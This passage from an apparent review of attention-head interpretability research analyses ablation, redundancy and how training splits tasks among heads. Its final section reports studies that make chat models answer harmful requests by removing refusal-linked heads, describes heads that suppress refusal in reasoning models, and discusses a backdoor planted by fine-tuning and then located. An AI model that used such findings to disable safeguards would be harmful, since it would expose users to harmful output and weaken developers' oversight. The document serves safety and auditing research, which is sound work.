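Independent contributions from the heads in Qwen-VL would also produce the 85.5%, so the figure alone doesn't show that the heads back one another up. An answer flips only when its lead falls below zero. If the usual colour leads by 3 logits and ten heads add 0.5 each to that lead, removing any one head doesn't flip the answer but removing all ten does, even if no head compensates for the loss of another.

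Removing a single head lowered the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, even in models where the effect was distributed. If the heads were perfect substitutes, the lead would not have changed. Lietzow and colleagues therefore describe the heads as making partial contributions, although they present the percentages as a measure of redundancy. Partial contribution is the better reading, but the remaining heads may also compensate somewhat when one is removed. The study reports the effect of removing the whole group only in flipped answers. Comparing the fall in the lead after removing all 21 heads with the sum of the falls from removing each head alone would help settle the question.

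### Tests for a finished group

A group of heads should pass tests of necessity, sufficiency and completeness, each of which detects a different mistake. Suppose a task requires head C and either A or B, and head D is not involved. The intact model scores 2, and removing A doesn't change the score because B takes over. The table gives the scores for six possible lists of heads.

| List | Model without the list (should be 0) | List alone (should be 2) | List alone, without A (should be 2) |
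|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The necessity test in the second column rules out only the list with A alone. The sufficiency test in the third also rules out lists that lack part of the chain. The list "A, C" passes both tests although it omits the backup, and only the completeness test reveals the omission. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* measures completeness differently, by the damage from removing the whole circuit, and by that standard the list with C alone would pass.

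The three tests do not rule out the useless head D. A list of every head in the model would pass them all, so each listed head should also make a difference after at least one removal of other heads.

Showing that a group of heads is necessary requires comparing it with random groups, as in a screen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines necessity as the accuracy after removing a random set minus the accuracy after removing the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The random set has as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. Across five models, most circuits passed this test for five of the six tasks, but not for Boolean logic.

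Most of those circuits failed a stricter comparison. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were found with one method, and by 5.4 points more with a second method. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, so groups made only of heads may do better. Still, a group whose removal lowers accuracy more than removing random sets may be important for every task, so removing the group found for an unrelated task is a useful second control.

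A head can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) used a frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B to control a simulated robot arm. Zeroing head 26.28, which copies tokens in English text, lowered the success rate from 63% to 10%, while zeroing a control head in the same layer lowered it to 47%. Yet the four heads Bektursun had selected using tests on text and bit patterns were not enough alone for any task. Comparison with a single control head is also weak evidence. When Bektursun removed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn, head 26.28 ranked fourth.

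Completeness is the hardest of the three to test. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible subsets to remove. Gong and colleagues tested one subset, the three name movers. They removed it from the full model and from a model reduced to the circuit, then measured the gap between the resulting drops. In the body of the September 2026 version, the gap is 0.47 logits for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. Adding eight random heads instead left it at 0.50. That version's abstract gives 0.75 and 0.21 for the first two figures.

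The smallest gap, 0.18, came from adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, only one of which was a known backup. A list can thus match the model's response to one removal even when few of its heads are known backups. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed each set of eight along with the name movers, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from removing the known backups. On average, the two differed by 0.99 logits for the heads from conditional co-ablation, 1.71 for the heads with the largest effects and 1.24 for random heads. Conditional co-ablation was therefore only a quarter of a logit better than random choice. A more demanding test of completeness would remove each functional group in the circuit in turn, and reserve some of these removals until the list of heads is final.

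## How training divides a job among heads

Removing heads from a trained model can show that several heads share a job, but not why training produced more than one. Many ways of dividing the work give the same training loss, so something other than the loss must favour one over another. Possible explanations include random damage during training, correction by later layers, faster learning, limits on what one head can store, and the order in which the model learns features. Most of the evidence comes from models with one or two layers.

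### Dropout and gradual correction

In 2022, Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 Small has backup name movers because of dropout, a training technique that zeroes a random subset of activations at each step. When this zeroes a name mover's output, the loss is lower if another head can supply the missing name, so training should favour backups.

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. It might still make backups more common. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout and comparing how the two versions respond to ablation.

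Rushing and Nanda pointed to another explanation, the iterative-inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer moves the residual stream a little closer to a good prediction, starting from the output of earlier layers. Suppose the right answer should lead by 4 logits, and an early head contributes 2 of them. A later head adds half of what is still missing, which is 1, for a total of 3. Without the early head, the later head adds half of 4, for a total of 2. Removing the early head therefore lowers the score by 1 instead of 2, even though no heads were removed during training. The later head's response is useful in ordinary training because the early head contributes more on some texts than on others.

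If the hypothesis is right, later heads should respond in proportion to the shortfall, and few of them should be idle in the intact model. This agrees with the nearly linear responses that Ahmad and colleagues and Gong and colleagues found when they weakened the name movers in steps. The hypothesis fits less well with the observation that previous-token and induction heads seem to benefit little from self-repair. It also fits less well with the tokens on which later components restored more than the removed head had contributed, because a process that only narrows the gap would not overshoot. Nor can the hypothesis explain why two heads in the same layer share a job, since neither can respond to the other's output.

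### Several induction heads where one would do

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied heads in the same layer by training a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give the label that had followed that character earlier. There were 50 characters and five labels, and each character's label changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorise the pairings.

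All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, although the training did not use dropout. The strongest, head 3, formed first. With the other seven switched off, the model got about 98% of the sequences right. It also got about 98% right with only head 3 switched off, and 99.99% with all eight heads active.

Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive. When they switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, each one lowered the loss, whether or not they included head 3. This shows that every head helps, but not that the additivity ratio is one. The model also reaches high accuracy with either head 3 alone or the other seven heads, a result that is consistent with the heads being substitutes or additive.

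The model did not need eight heads to learn the task, but the extra heads made learning faster. The researchers retrained it with only one second-layer head active throughout, once for each head. Every version reached the same near-perfect performance on the training data, but later than the full model. Training head 3 together with any one other head brought the learning curve much closer to the full model's.

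A simplified calculation suggests why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the quality of the previous-token head, the induction head's QK circuit and its OV circuit, so that the induction head's output is $abc$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$(1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If they start at 0.2, it is about 0.04, four times as high. Each part improves slowly until the others have improved, so the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. With eight heads, it is more likely that at least one starts from favourable values.

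With several heads, the factor $1 - abc$ becomes 1 minus the sum of all the heads' products. Once the first head has formed, this factor shrinks for all of them, and the others stop growing before they are fully formed. That would explain the heads' unequal strengths, but not the order in which they appeared. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, as expected, but head 1, the second to form in the full model, was the third slowest on its own.

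Another possibility is that later heads form to correct the first one's errors. Singh and colleagues tested this and found mixed evidence. On its own, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If the other heads had specialised in those failures, they should have done better on them than overall, but they generally did worse. Head 5, for example, got 56% of them right, compared with 65% of all sequences. Those sequences may simply have been harder.

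The result was different when the researchers forced each head to attend to the right label, so that only its copying could fail. Head 3 was relatively worse at copying two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5, which formed later, made almost no mistakes on those two. However, head 3 now failed on only 58 sequences, so any specialisation affects a tiny part of the task. Only head 1 did better on those sequences than it did overall.

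### Heads that look alike but do not simply add up

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found a different kind of sharing in a model of the same size trained on a similar task. This time each character kept the same label throughout training. The model eventually learned to copy whichever of the two labels in the sequence belonged to the final character, even when that label followed the wrong character.

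On average, the eight second-layer heads had nearly identical attention patterns. Each put about 0.8 of its attention on the right label, and that share never got much closer to 1. However, two heads could differ widely on individual sequences.

The researchers then sharpened one head's attention by lowering the temperature of its softmax, which multiplies the differences between its scores. Halving the temperature turns weights of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06. Sharpening a head improved performance when it was the only one active, but often made performance worse when all eight were active. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that the heads store the associations between characters and labels in superposition.

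The sharpening test can give the same result without superposition, though. Suppose three heads put 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60 of their attention on the right label and the rest on the wrong one, and the model chooses the label with the higher total. The right label gets 1.55 out of 3, so the model chooses it. Halving the first head's temperature lowers its attention on the right label from 0.40 to 0.31 and the total to 1.46, so the model chooses the wrong label, even though the heads' outputs still simply add up. The test does show that the heads make mistakes on different sequences and that the other heads usually outweigh those mistakes, but this could also be true of complementary heads.

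The two training setups differed in several ways.

| | 2024 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 50, with one image each | 12,800, with 20 images each |
| Labels | Five, reassigned in every sequence | Fixed for each character |
| What the heads must learn | One rule for matching and copying | Thousands of separate associations |
| Position encoding | Rotary | Learned for each position |
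| Second-layer heads | Unequal in strength | Alike on average |
| Main test of how heads combine | Switching heads on and off | Sharpening one head's attention |

The number of associations is the most plausible reason for the different results. One head can implement a general rule, but eight heads with eight dimensions each have little room for 12,800 separate facts. The studies also used different tests, which may explain some of the difference. Training the 2025 model on different numbers of characters and running both tests on each version would separate the two effects.

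### How many heads a job needs

Sometimes a single head cannot do a job well, however long it trains. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a case in a model with one attention layer. Each prompt contains 40 examples, which pair a list of numbers $x_\ell$ with an answer $y_\ell$, followed by a new list $x_q$. Each answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in its list, plus some noise. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to use the examples to predict the answer for $x_q$.

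After training, two numbers were enough to describe each head. The first, $\omega_h$, sets how strongly the head favours examples similar to the new list, and the second, $\mu_h$, scales its output:

$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_\ell A^h_\ell\, y_\ell, \qquad A^h_\ell \propto \exp(\omega_h\, x_\ell \cdot x_q)$$

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so its output always contains something close to the plain average of the answers, which is not part of the solution. The trained models removed it with a pair of heads, one with positive $\omega$ and $\mu$ and one with the same values negated. When $\omega$ is small, the first head's attention weights are approximately

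$$A_\ell \approx \frac{1}{L}\big[1 + \omega\,(x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q\big]$$

where $L$ is the number of examples and $\bar x$ is their average. Adding the two heads' outputs cancels the 1 and doubles the rest:

$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{L} \sum_\ell (x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q\; y_\ell$$

This is essentially one step of gradient descent on the regression problem in the prompt. In the trained two-head model, $\omega$ was about 0.13 and $\mu$ about 3.5. With three or four heads, the positive values of $\mu$ still added up to about 3.5 and the negative ones to about −3.5, so only the way the heads divided these totals changed. In one four-head model, the weights of the spare head shrank to zero. Whether this happened depended on the random starting weights.

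The next experiment had two tasks. Each list contained six numbers, and the model had to predict two answers, one depending on numbers 1 to 4 and the other on numbers 3 to 6.

| Heads | Division after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | The head serves both tasks and gives extra weight to numbers 3 and 4 |
| 2 | One positive and one negative head serve both tasks |
| 3 | All three heads contribute to both tasks |
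| 4 | Each task has its own pair of heads |

With three heads, the pattern varied between runs. In the run the researchers analysed, one head was negative for the first task and positive for the second. An invented example modelled on that run shows how this can work.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega$ for numbers 1–2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $\omega$ for numbers 3–4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
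| $\omega$ for numbers 5–6 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mu$ for task 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| $\mu$ for task 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

A task's reliance on a group of numbers is the sum, over all heads, of each head's $\omega$ times its $\mu$. For task 1, numbers 1–2 give 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, numbers 3–4 give 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and numbers 5–6 give 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Task 1 therefore relies equally on the four numbers it needs and ignores the other two. The same calculation gives the correct result for task 2. The values in each row of $\mu$ sum to zero, so the plain average of the answers also cancels.

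Removing head 3 would disturb both tasks. Task 1 would begin to depend on numbers 5–6, and the averages would no longer cancel. In the four-head model, removing one head disturbs only the task its pair performs.

The researchers trained models on only two tasks. For $N$ tasks, they expect each task to get its own pair of heads when there are at least $2N$ heads, and tasks to share heads when there are more than two but fewer than $2N$. They call this sharing superposition, but it may not qualify under the stricter definition, because in this approximation the three heads carry both tasks without interference.

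The same algebra suggests that $N + 1$ heads are enough. Each task needs its own row of $\mu$ values, every row must sum to zero, and $H$ heads allow $H - 1$ independent rows of this kind. Three shared heads would therefore have produced nearly the same predictions as the four-head model, so a shortage of heads cannot explain why each task got its own pair in that model. The small terms omitted from the approximation may favour separate pairs, or gradient descent may reach separate pairs more easily.

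Heads can also lack the capacity to store where to attend. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) considers $m$ items, each of which must attend to a particular partner. The limited resource is the total key dimension $D_K$, which is the number of heads times each head's key dimension $d_k$. If the embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are items, they overlap, so each item's query contains traces of other items.

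In Adler's construction, the score for the right partner grows in proportion to $d_k$. The noise in a head that serves $B$ items grows roughly as

$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

so a head that serves fewer items can manage with a smaller key dimension. A single head for all $m$ items needs a budget of the order of $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$. Dividing the items among $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads reduces this to $(m/d_{\text{model}}) \log m$. For 512 items and 64 dimensions, that is about 400 compared with 50, ignoring constant factors. Adler proved that no design can do much better than the second figure. The first applies only to this type of construction, so a cleverer single head might need less.

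Trained models followed the prediction closely. Across different numbers of items and dimensions, the smallest budget that worked was about 1.19 times $(m/d_{\text{model}}) \log m$ ($R^2 = 0.94$). The best number of heads rose with $m/d_{\text{model}}$. A full transformer layer that used GPT-2's token embeddings also did better with several heads than with one.

This gives a reason for complementary heads even when every token has only one place to attend. It may also help explain the difference between the two experiments with handwritten characters. Both models had a 64-dimensional residual stream, which is enough to keep 50 characters apart but leaves 200 characters per dimension when there are 12,800. But Adler's theory covers only where heads attend, and a good fit for the number of heads does not show that trained heads divide the items into separate blocks as the construction does.

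### Specialisation in stages

Capacity limits determine which divisions are possible, but they don't explain how training arrives at one. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* studies this process in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each sequence consists of random tokens, one of which also carries a signal made up of hidden features. The heads have to find that token, and the model averages their attention.

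The simplest case has two features, one that is the same in every sequence and one that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. At first all the heads move together towards the constant feature, because it helps each of them equally. They separate only later, with some responding to the positive form of the second feature and others to the negative form.

The delay occurs because the heads respond almost equally to the second feature at first. In a model with $D$ dimensions, the random differences between them start on the order of $1/\sqrt{D}$ and grow exponentially. With 10,000 dimensions, the difference starts at about 0.01 and must double six to seven times to reach 1. In a simulation of that size, the heads began to learn the constant feature at about time 1 and to separate at about time 10.

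The heads then learn further features in order, starting with those that vary most. With an ordinary softmax, each head learns a combination of features, such as the positive form of one and the negative form of another. If too many heads have moved to one side of a feature, some may later cross to the other. Heads that look like duplicates at an early checkpoint may therefore become complementary, and an early division may not be the final one.

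Specialised heads also cause a problem in this model. On a sequence with the negative form, the heads for the positive form have nothing to find, but their attention must still sum to one. Suppose there are ten tokens and two heads. One head puts all its attention on the right token, and the other spreads its attention evenly over the nine wrong ones. The average weight on the right token is only 0.5, and the squared error is

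$$(1 - 0.5)^2 + 9 \times \Big(\frac{0.5}{9}\Big)^2 \approx 0.28$$

The error would be zero if the second head could switch itself off and the model rescaled the output. A fixed weight for each head does not solve the problem, because the same head is useful on other sequences. A surplus head that matches none of the features adds noise to every sequence.

Changing how the model normalises attention helps. In one version, each head's softmax has an extra constant in the denominator, so its weights add up to much less than one when all its scores are low. In another, all the heads share one denominator, so high scores in some heads reduce the weights of the others. The second version reaches the lowest possible error if there are enough heads, and each head tends to learn one feature. In trained language models, attending to a default token with a small value vector has a similar effect.

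The spare heads in the regression model did no such harm. Each head had its own output scale, and because the same pair was useful on every prompt, training could reduce a spare head's scale to zero. So whether spare heads are harmful depends partly on whether the model can turn them off, and on whether they are useful for only some inputs.

### Pythia's checkpoints

The developers of the Pythia models published checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training, so researchers can see when heads take on a role in a real language model. Rivière and Trott (2025) did this for ambiguous words in *Start Making Sense(s)*, using examples such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how differently a model represented the word in two sentences and compared this with people's ratings of how related its two meanings were.

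At the end of training, the model with 14 million parameters explained 15% of the variation in the ratings and the one with 410 million explained 52%. Performance rose abruptly around training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The smaller model was close to its final level by step 2,000, after about 1.4% of its training, while larger models kept improving.

Rivière and Trott then looked for heads whose attention from the ambiguous word to the clarifying word rose and fell with performance. In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 fit this pattern most clearly. The 410M model had more candidates, mostly in the early layers but some near the final layer.

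In the original sentences, the clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would have scored well. The researchers therefore separated the words with phrases such as "kind of" and tried clarifying words of other types. The 14M model's heads did poorly on the changed sentences, but several of the 410M model's heads still attended to the right word. Removing the selected heads impaired both models, though the effect was clearer in the 14M model.

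The effect may be weaker in the larger model because other heads compensated, many heads each contributed a little, or the selection missed important ones. The timing does not distinguish these explanations either. The study used 154 checkpoints of the 14M model but only 20 of the 410M model, with none between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Heads that formed one after another in that interval would seem to have formed together. Other parts of a model also change early in training, so a head can improve at the same time as a behaviour without contributing to it.

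### How to trace a division

Researchers can trace how a division develops by repeating the tests for a finished model at each checkpoint, using the same prompts and splitting the results by feature. The screen should include all the heads every time, since some may have had the job early in training and lost it later. Ablating heads singly and jointly can show whether they began as duplicates and later diverged. Checkpoints should be closest together where performance changes fastest. Repeating the analysis on models with other random starting weights also helps. Heads should be matched across models by what they do, because head 3 in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in another.

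A head's role can change when only the heads in earlier layers change. In the 2025 model, the same second-layer heads carried out ordinary induction before they learned to look up fixed labels. Singh and colleagues located the change by combining layers from different checkpoints. When they replaced the second layer at earlier checkpoints with its final version, the model behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they instead froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing from then on. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, which changed what the second-layer heads did.

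Checkpoints can show the order of events, but intervening during training gives better evidence of the cause. In 2024, Singh and colleagues intervened by clamping, which means fixing one part of a computation at its ideal value from the start of training. When they supplied perfect attention, the model's ability to copy improved smoothly. Copying had seemed to appear suddenly at ordinary checkpoints because it normally develops together with the other parts. Each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as measuring a checkpoint on the same data, but a clamped model may need far fewer steps.

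Most of the explanations remain untested in large language models. The table gives a possible test for each.

| Explanation | Main evidence so far | Test in a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Similar compensation in a 7B model without it | Train the same model with and without dropout |
| Gradual correction | Linear responses, mostly on the name task | Weaken heads with other jobs in steps, at several checkpoints |
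| Faster learning | Two-layer models | Train with some heads switched off and compare the speed |
| Correcting leftover errors | Mixed results in one two-layer model | Check whether later heads do best where the first head failed |
| Capacity | Single-layer models | Divide the same total key dimension among different numbers of heads |
| Staged specialisation | A solvable model and simulations | Measure how far heads in a group diverge across closely spaced checkpoints |

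The tests for gradual correction, leftover errors and staged specialisation need only published checkpoints, if those were saved close enough together. The other three tests require training new models.

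## Locating safety-relevant behaviour in attention heads

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Several studies each trace refusal or sycophancy to a small share of a model's heads. If they are right, auditors could look for the behaviour in those heads, but damage to a few heads could also disable a safeguard. If the behaviour depends on many heads, testing a few reveals little about it. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

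### Heads that support refusal

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored heads by how much removing them affects a chat model's safety, then used a procedure called Sahara to search for groups of such heads. In models such as Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, removing certain heads made the model less safe but had little effect on its helpfulness. The researchers also found overlapping safety heads in models fine-tuned from the same base model, so safety training seems to build partly on heads the base model already had.

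Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found a similar concentration in four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They ranked heads by their contribution to the model's internal refusal signal and tested each model on 50 harmful requests. Harmful answers became much more common as they removed more of the top-ranked heads. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a request it normally refuses after they removed 50 of its 1,024 heads.

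The researchers ranked the heads separately for each request, so the 50 heads could differ from one request to the next. Some heads ranked near the top for every request, which suggests a shared core. Removing one fixed group of heads and testing the model on new requests would be a better test of whether refusal depends on that group.

Removing many heads also damages the model in other ways. With 150 heads removed, 36% of Qwen-7B's replies were vague statements that it did not understand the request, and with 200 removed, 46% were. A judge that looks only for harmful content would count these replies as safe. A test of refusal therefore needs a separate check that the model still works.

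The studies disagree about where the important heads are. According to Huang and colleagues, Sahara found them mainly in early layers, while their own ranking found them in the middle and later layers. Both studies included Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference. The choice of measure might explain it. Ranking heads by their contribution to the refusal signal favours those near the end of a chain, while ablation can also pick up the heads that supply them with information. *ASGuard* (2025) reports a rerun of Sahara that found relevant heads in both early and late layers, but the rerun used a lenient threshold, counting every head with a score above zero.

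A head can rank highly without being necessary to the model. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that refusal barely changed when they removed their top-ranked heads.

The list of heads also depends on the kind of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals that occur because the model does not know the answer. Removing heads specific to knowledge-based refusals usually weakened the internal signal for that kind of refusal more than removing random heads did. Removing heads common to both kinds had smaller and less consistent effects. Wording matters too. In the *ASGuard* comparison, Sahara tended to find heads that were active across many attempts to get around refusal and more often missed heads that mattered only for particular phrasings.

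### Whole heads or smaller units

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for a whole group of components at once instead of scoring heads one by one. They gave each component of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B an on/off switch and trained the switches to find a small group that a chosen behaviour depends on.

The researchers first tried this on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave as an attacker wants. They had added the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, so they knew the behaviour was new. In Llama, removing 0.42% of the components lowered one trigger's success rate from 100% to 0% on familiar kinds of prompts and to 0.4% on others. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. This is good evidence that the backdoor was concentrated in a few components, but a behaviour learned from 1,000 examples may be more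 concentrated than refusal, which developers train for much longer.

For refusal, Yu and colleagues repeated the search with different components. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Components removed | Share removed | Harmful answers, familiar kind of request | Harmful answers, other requests | Fall in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8% | 7.9% | – |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 5.5 points |
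| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 5.5 points |
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 10.4 points |

The heads-only search removed about 91 heads, three times as many as the mixed search, but it affected refusal less and damaged general ability more. These results support the idea that refusal is concentrated, but not in whole heads. Attention may still matter, because *SafeSeek* uses "neuron" for any single output of a weight matrix, including matrices in attention layers. A neurons-only group can therefore contain parts of many heads.

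A search of this kind can also find the wrong components. The training rewards any set of switches that produces the desired change, so the search may select components whose absence pushes the model towards harmful answers, rather than those that normally produce refusals. Repeating the search from different starting points would help to distinguish the two cases. If each run returned a different group, none of them could be called the location of refusal.

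Yu and colleagues also looked for a small group that is sufficient for refusal. The group they found contained 0.32% of Llama's heads (about three) and 1.38% of its neurons. It gave no harmful answers by itself, but a broken model would give none either. *SafeSeek* includes an example of this problem. When the team left out one part of the training method, the backdoor's success rate fell to 0%, but so did the model's score on school mathematics problems, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. The team rightly called this a collapse. To show that the small group is sufficient for refusal, they would need to check that it produces genuine refusals and treats harmless requests differently.

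Fine-tuning a model to be more helpful often makes it less safe. With a standard method, the share of harmless responses on one test fell from 95.0% to 89.3%. When Yu and colleagues protected the components they had found, the share fell only to about 94%. These components evidently matter for refusal, though others may too.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads work against refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high during the reasoning, and fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. In well-aligned models, the score fell little or not at all. They conclude that the poorly aligned models intend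 to refuse until something suppresses the intention.

The probe may have partly measured whether the topic was harmful, rather than whether the model was refusing. The refusals in its training data were responses to harmful requests, while the ordinary answers came from a set of general conversations, so the probe could reach its accuracy of over 95% by recognising harmful topics.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, separated the two possibilities in Qwen3-4B. They built one probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and another to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. The first probe worked throughout the text, but the second failed within the chain of thought, where its scores for refusals and answers overlapped. In this model at least, a strong signal during the reasoning shows only that the model represents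 the request as harmful, not that the model is about to refuse.

To find the source of the drop, Yin and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the probe's score at that point. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Removing 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10% in poorly aligned models. If this means 3% of all heads, it is about 31 heads in a model with 1,024. Two of the intact models gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of plain harmful requests, and to 38% and 19% of disguised ones.

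This result counts actual answers, so unlike the drop in the probe's score, it does not depend on what the probe measures. But all the requests were harmful, so the test cannot show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones. Yin and colleagues name self-repair and superposition as limits of their ablations. They preferred to fine-tune on the 700 examples with the largest drops, which lowered the rates for plain harmful requests to 3% and 5%.

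Yan and colleagues looked for heads with the opposite role. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-4B receives an empty thinking section, and some heads attend strongly to it when the model is about to refuse. With thinking switched on, one of these heads attended mainly to a different token. The most influential heads were in the lower layers. Removing them lowered the second probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did, although a lower score is weaker evidence than a change in the answers. The model gave harmful responses more often with thinking on (22.9%) than off (15.4%). An auditor who tested only one mode could be misled about both the heads and the behaviour.

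Some heads promote refusal and others suppress it, so the effects of removing a mixed group can largely cancel out even when every head in it affects refusal. A similar cancellation probably explains the most puzzling result on sycophancy.

### Six sycophancy heads that seem to cancel

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it. They used 948 situations in which someone is under pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. A system prompt gave the model one of four personas. Three were sycophantic (one values harmony, one seeks approval and one fears conflict), and the fourth, which was balanced and honest, served as the baseline.

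The team individually zero-ablated each of the 96 heads in six of the model's layers, then zero-ablated the most important ones in groups. They measured the effect on the model's next-token distribution as a KL divergence. The table gives the additivity ratios, which are the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects.

| | Harmony | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the top six heads | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
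| Ratio for the top ten heads | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.27 |
| Top ten as a share of the layer's effect | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

For the first two personas, removing all of the top six heads changed the output about as much as removing an average one of them. Jain and colleagues write that the heads "compensate for each other almost entirely" when all six are missing, but a missing head cannot compensate for anything. Heads that back one another up would instead give a ratio above one.

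Cancellation fits these numbers much better. Suppose that removing each of $n$ heads changes the logits by a similar amount and that the changes simply add up. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the changes, with tokens weighted as in the KL divergence. For small changes,

$$\text{ratio} \approx 1 + (n - 1)\,c$$

For six heads, a ratio of 0.17 gives a $c$ of about −0.17, close to the minimum of −0.2, at which the changes cancel completely. For ten heads, a ratio of 1.48 requires a $c$ of only 0.05, so a slight tendency for the heads to push in the same direction would explain it without any backup.

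The results for pairs of heads, which cover the harmony persona, point in the same direction. Jain and colleagues label three pairs as mutual backups, with ratios from 0.16 to 0.28. In any pair, the larger single effect is at least half the sum of the two, so a ratio below 0.5 means that removing both heads did less than removing the more important one alone. Removing the second head undid part of the damage. Two heads in a simple chain would not produce this result. A ceiling on the score is also unlikely to explain it, since removing the top ten heads had 12 times the effect of removing the top six. Components outside the pair might have responded more strongly to the loss of both heads, but the two heads would still not be each other's backups.

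Three other pairs, which the study calls cooperative, had KL ratios from 1.43 to 1.74. Two heads that make the same change independently would have a ratio of 2, so these heads may just push the output in the same direction.

All these effects are small. For the harmony persona, removing the top six heads produced a divergence of 0.0057 nats, roughly the same as moving a token's probability from 50% to 55%.

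Sycophancy may well be spread far beyond ten heads, but the shares in the last row of the table don't establish this. They appear to be measured against the effect of zeroing a layer's entire output, which damages everything the layer does. The divergence also counts any change in wording, whether or not the reply becomes less sycophantic. A better test would score the replies for sycophancy after removing the ten heads and after removing ten random heads from the same layers.

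The study also treats a head as specific to sycophancy if zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation. For two heads in layer 22, zero ablation did about 7 to 12 times as much damage as mean ablation. This suggests the opposite, that the model uses the output of these heads mostly as a constant.

A more basic problem is that most of the sycophancy in the experiment was role-play that the system prompts had asked for. A judge model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.35 with the baseline persona to between 0.87 and 0.94 with the sycophantic ones. A head that attends to the persona description would look like a sycophancy head, and one of the two layer-22 heads did shift its attention towards that description under all three personas.

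The prompt may also explain why removing internal signals had so little effect. Adding eight directions from the approval-seeking runs to a baseline run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, but removing such directions at one layer changed the output less than 7% as much as zeroing the layer did. The persona description was still in the context, so heads in later layers could read it again.

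Jain and colleagues tested whether the three kinds of sycophancy remain distinguishable without personas. They wrote 80 scenarios in which only the situation creates the pressure, and a probe at layer 18 distinguished the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy. But each kind had its own type of situation, such as a hostile colleague or a chance of promotion, so the probe may have detected the type of situation rather than the kind of sycophancy. Because they ablated no heads in this test, it remains unclear which heads matter when Gemma agrees with a user without being told to play a role.

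### Training refusal to use more heads

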